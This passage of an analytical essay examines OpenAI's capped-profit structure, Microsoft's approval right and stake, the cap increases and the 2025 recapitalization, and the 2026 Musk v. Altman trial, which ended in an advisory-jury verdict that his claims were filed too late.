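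Such decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, counted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft's share was 85%, so it could give or withhold that approval alone. If that figure includes the full $1 billion, the other limited partners had contributed about $176 million between them, and new investors would have had to add more than $820 million to end Microsoft's majority. Microsoft's share instead grew, and Wetter acknowledged at the trial that the company had at one point supplied 98% of the capital.

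Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake. This can also be true, because employees and the nonprofit held stakes too, and an investor's share of the capital need not equal its share of the profits.

Microsoft's executives denied that it controlled OpenAI. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", and Nadella testified that it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control. This is accurate for the running of OpenAI, since investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025) and Microsoft could not dismiss the chief executive or order the release of a model. But Microsoft could stop OpenAI's nonprofit from reorganizing or merging the company, so "zero voting rights" leaves out its most important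 power.

After July 2019, the veto also let Microsoft block a merger between OpenAI and a like-minded organization, which OpenAI had said it was willing to pursue to avoid an unsafe race. OpenAI might have argued that Microsoft had to consent because investors had agreed that the mission came first, but it relied on Microsoft as its only cloud provider. The veto also did little to keep the cap from being raised, since Microsoft had no obvious reason to refuse a larger return.

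Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, so there is no known case of it overruling the nonprofit in this way. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI's leaders had little reason to propose anything they expected Microsoft to refuse. The approval right became crucial in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to remove the caps.

Brockman also told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. This claim is unconfirmed. GeekWire's account of the filings mentions the approval right but not a right to a seat, and Microsoft had no seat when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Brockman may have described a term that the companies later dropped, or Kahn, who paraphrased him on this point, may have misunderstood him.

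Reid Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI's nonprofit when Microsoft invested. OpenAI's published rule on conflicts of interest did not mention directors who also sat on an investor's board.

### The criticism of 2020

In early 2020 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation by the reporter Karen Hao, who argued that the search for money had led OpenAI steadily away from its founding principles. According to the summary in *OpenAI Under Fire*, she described an organization that had grown secretive, making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press. Some critics she reported on raised a new objection to the 100x cap, calling it a ploy to make people expect exaggerated returns. On this view, the cap served as advertising because it implied that investors might make 100 times their money. OpenAI did need to attract investors, but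 the objection assumes that they would believe this, and in the same paperwork OpenAI told them to think of their investment as a donation.

The dispute over Microsoft intensified in September 2020, after news that the company had exclusively licensed GPT-3. Musk tweeted, "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Altman replied privately in October, in text messages listed by The Verge. He said OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, but OpenAI could still release its own work and would keep selling access to the model. Musk answered that OpenAI would gain nothing by looking like a hypocrite, and suggested that it at least change its name.

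Altman's explanation weakens the claim that the license showed Microsoft had captured OpenAI, because other companies could still build on GPT-3 through OpenAI, though they could not have their own copy. The approval right and the exclusive cloud contract were better evidence for Musk's view than the license he criticized. Even so, OpenAI could depend on Microsoft without being controlled by it, and Altman's messages suggest that he thought the dependence was worth accepting.

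Nadella testified that Musk never contacted him to object in 2019, in 2020 or when Microsoft invested again in 2023. But Microsoft had noticed the tweet. Its executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI at a meeting in October 2020, according to notes cited in a court order, and Nadella told them they needed to think about Musk's perspective. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in January 2026 the judge in Musk's case found enough evidence that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing" to let a jury decide.

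## How the cap was changed, removed and argued over in court, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and they seem to have done so. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments. But in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the terms had changed in investors' favor, with the caps rising by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge this.

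### A cap that rises every year

A 100x cap that rises 20% a year reaches about 250x after five years and 620x after ten, and it passes 1,000x in the thirteenth year. Irpan had relayed critics' question about whether 100x might later become 1,000x. Four years later, OpenAI had apparently agreed to annual increases that would eventually raise the cap that far.

There is a reasonable case for some increase, because a fixed cap lowers investors' maximum annual return the longer they wait, and OpenAI had warned them that they might wait a very long time. But 20% a year is a lot. Over twenty years, it raises a first-round investor's maximum return from 26% a year to more than 40%. And if OpenAI grew by less than 20% a year, its investors' limits would grow faster than the company, making a surplus for the nonprofit less likely.

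Microsoft's January 2023 memo supports the press reports, since its $92 billion return on $13 billion grew at the same rate and from the same year as in those reports. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a goal, but the match suggests it was also the contractual limit.

Some arithmetic also suggests that the $92 billion was a cap rather than a forecast. The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites a rumor in Forbes that Microsoft's first $1 billion had a cap of 20x. That would account for $20 billion and leave $72 billion for the other $12 billion invested, a multiple of exactly six, which fits Altman's "single digits". The rumor may be wrong, but a forecast would be unlikely to produce such round numbers.

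Testifying about the $92 billion in May 2026, Nadella said the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk". OpenAI had also pointed to investors' risk when it defended the 100x cap in 2019.

### Whether 100x would have limited anyone

An exhibit from the trial between Musk and OpenAI revealed other investors in the first round. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, the university put in $20 million, a fund of the startup incubator Y Combinator $10 million, and a trust of the Google engineer Paul Buchheit $3 million. Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation each put in $50 million.

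The exhibit listed a "target redemption" of $2 billion for Michigan's stake. The Next Web treated this as the stake's current value, and The EduLedger cautioned that it might be a placeholder. The figure is more likely the cap on Michigan's return, because a market valuation would hardly come to exactly 100 times the investment.

Whether Michigan would have reached the cap depends on what OpenAI was worth in 2019 and how much later fundraising diluted the original stake. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. The Asia Business Daily's *Microsoft Expects $92 Billion Profit from OpenAI Investment* puts the 2019 value at around $1 billion, which agrees with the reported price of Khosla's stake. A looser estimate is $3 billion or less. The table assumes the first investors bought ordinary shares and shows how much of their original percentage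 they would need to have kept for their holding to be worth 100 times its cost.

| OpenAI's valuation | If worth $1 billion in 2019 | If worth $3 billion in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| $29 billion (2023) | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| $300 billion (spring 2025) | 33% | 100% |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | 20% | 60% |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | 12% | 35% |

At a starting value of $1 billion, the first investors would have stayed below 100x only if dilution had cut their holdings to less than a fifth of their original percentage. That would take nine rounds like the one in which the Japanese investor SoftBank put money in, which reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27%. The first investors had therefore probably passed 100x on paper by October 2025, though this is much less certain if the starting value was $3 billion.

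The cap limited payouts to investors, though, and OpenAI had little to pay out. The Next Web reported that it was losing $14 billion a year. Investors could also make money by selling their stakes. In December 2023 Fortune reported that a pending tender offer, an organized sale of existing stakes, implied that Khosla's stake was worth billions. But if Michigan could collect at most $2 billion, a buyer taking over its capped stake had no reason to pay more than that, unless they were counting on the 20% increases or on the removal of the cap. The cap could therefore hold down the price of a stake years before OpenAI distributed any profit.

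OpenAI's rise in value from $1 billion to $852 billion in seven years weakens the 2019 complaint that 100x was a limit in name only. Such growth is extremely rare, but because OpenAI achieved it, a fixed 100x cap would probably have cost its first investors a lot of money.

However, the first round was a small part of what the nonprofit stood to give up to investors. The five investors in the exhibit put in $133 million, so at 100x they could collect at most $13.3 billion. Microsoft could collect up to $92 billion, almost seven times as much, despite its lower multiples.

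The newer investors objected to the caps. Weiss cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on the company changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. Investors would be unlikely to bargain over a limit they never expected to reach. Their caps were presumably far below 100x, so their demand is better evidence about the later multiples than about the original one.

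### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm, by then a limited liability company, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have exchanged its complete control for a "significant interest" in the new company's shares. The plan would have ended both of the main protections of 2019, the nonprofit's control and its right to everything above the caps.

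The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the plan. In April 2025 a group that included AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates asked them to stop it in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. It warned that the plan would "eliminate most, if not all, of the governance safeguards" OpenAI had insisted on.

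On May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still planned to remove the profit caps, and Altman wrote that it would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who led the open letter, welcomed the concession on control but asked whether commercial goals would still be legally subordinate to the mission. Hedley said the 2019 announcement had "made the primacy of the mission very clear" but the new statements had not.

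OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft's Michael Wetter confirmed in a deposition that its approval right from 2019 covered this change. Microsoft was in a strong bargaining position because the SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year.

Microsoft and OpenAI argued over what OpenAI was worth. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft argued for the lower value because it was exchanging a capped claim for a percentage of the company, and a claim of fixed size is a larger percentage of a less valuable company. For example, $92 billion is 26% of Goldman's figure and 52% of Morgan Stanley's highest. They settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, before SoftBank's investment diluted it.

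The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025, and neither attorney general objected. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. At the $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion, already more than $92 billion.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business in return for the $250 billion Azure commitment and rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032. The nonprofit's board could no longer cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, because an independent panel would now have to decide that.

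### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI's *Our structure* argues that ordinary shares help the company raise capital and keep staff, and that they tie the Foundation's resources to OpenAI's growth. In his letter of May 2025, Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did because many companies were building AGI.

The second argument is hard to reconcile with the investors' behavior. If competition meant that OpenAI would never earn enough to reach the caps, the caps would have cost investors nothing and OpenAI could have left them in place. Although investors generally dislike unusual terms, these investors were asking for the removal of a limit, which is worth paying for only if there is some chance of exceeding it.

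Weiss gives OpenAI better support. He argues that caps do little to restrain a strategic investor such as Microsoft, which can profit in other ways, and that they may backfire. An investor with limited upside has less reason to sacrifice present value for a larger future gain, and stricter safety standards can require that sacrifice. This could happen with an investor close to the cap, but that investor would also gain little from the kind of reckless gamble on AGI that the caps' supporters feared. I therefore don't expect caps to reliably improve or worsen safety.

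Critics argued that the nonprofit had sold its claim on a potentially enormous surplus. How good a deal it got depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out and how much it owed under the caps. The two investor groups above account for about $105 billion of the amount owed, but OpenAI has not published the caps of its later investors or its employees, so the table uses two invented totals. It leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake and any future dilution.

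| Total payouts | Nonprofit's share if the caps totaled $200 billion | Nonprofit's share if the caps totaled $500 billion | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better with ordinary shares than under the old capped terms if OpenAI becomes a merely large company, but much worse if it becomes as valuable as its founders hoped. If the caps totaled $500 billion, the old terms would pay the Foundation more once payouts exceeded about $676 billion.

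But if the 20% annual increases applied to every investor, $500 billion of caps would grow to $3.1 trillion in ten years, and the old terms would then be better only above about $4.2 trillion. OpenAI may therefore have conceded much of the surplus in 2023, long before the public fight over it.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The share price would have to grow about 17% a year, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. The warrant restores some of the Foundation's old claim on extreme success, but OpenAI has described the additional equity only as "significant", so outsiders cannot tell how much the Foundation would receive.

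### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI says the Foundation still controls OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the shares, but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. GeekWire described it as a minority shareholder in a company it "had once controlled", which is right about the shares but overlooks these special voting rights.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its power. When the recapitalization closed, all but one of its directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. A single board had run both the nonprofit and the partnership in 2019, so this overlap was not much of a change. The directors' duty changed more. The partnership had to put the Charter first, even if investors lost everything, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' financial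 interests. The Foundation is now one of the largest shareholders, so it gains whenever the share price rises.

Formal control had also proved weak before the recapitalization. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then agreed within five days to take him back after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Weiss argues that even directors with no financial interest may give in to the people who supply a company's money and computing power if the company would otherwise fail. On that view, the Foundation has the right to replace directors but may find it very hard to use.

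### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on August 5, 2024, and his complaint that November contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. The only two claims that went forward were breach of charitable trust, which alleged that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos.

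Much of the case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. (The Ringer (2026) reverses these periods, but the three-year period for the trust claim fits the verdict form.) According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the claims were in time only if Musk learned of the alleged breach after August 2021.

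OpenAI argued that Musk had sued years too late, because he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and OpenAI had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps.

The reported terms of that investment contradict him. Fortune (2023) reported in January that OpenAI's investors still had their returns capped, and that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment. The later reports of 20% annual increases in the caps also make sense only if the caps still existed. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, so the structure must still have been in place then.

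Musk could reasonably have made the narrower argument that OpenAI gutted the cap in 2023 without removing it. The 20% increases appear in Microsoft's memo from the month of the deal, and a cap that grows that fast may never limit anything.

The evidence about what Musk knew earlier is also bad for him. Altman had sent him the term sheet in 2018 and the draft announcement in 2019, and Musk's money manager had read the term sheet. This does not prove that Musk studied the terms himself. He could also have known about the for-profit company without knowing about a breach, since a charity may lawfully control one, and he could say that the caps had reassured him. But he tweeted about Microsoft capturing OpenAI in September 2020, almost a year before the cut-off, and it is difficult to read that tweet as the view of someone who still thought the mission was safe.

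### The verdict and the appeal

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to dismiss the case over the deadline because the two sides disagreed about the facts. She left the question to a nine-member advisory jury, whose verdict she was free to reject. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims were filed too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found for Microsoft on the same ground. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

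The jury answered only the first question on the verdict form. It had heard about a journal in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out, but it did not have to decide what the entry proved. The court was already hearing evidence on remedies when the verdict came in, and Musk's expert had just begun explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

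OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". It was substantive in that the jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged betrayal. But as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out, there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". No court has ruled on whether OpenAI could lawfully create the capped-profit company in 2019 or loosen its caps later.

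The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The jury was advisory, which may matter on appeal. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond said that such a jury helps make an outcome look legitimate but that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would therefore mainly review the judge's own decision. Even if Musk won on the deadline, he would still have to prove the breach.

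Meanwhile OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on June 8 that the company had submitted preliminary documents to the SEC. It is unclear how far the appeal or the listing had progressed by December 2026. A listing would let the 2019 investors sell their shares at the market price, with no cap on their returns.
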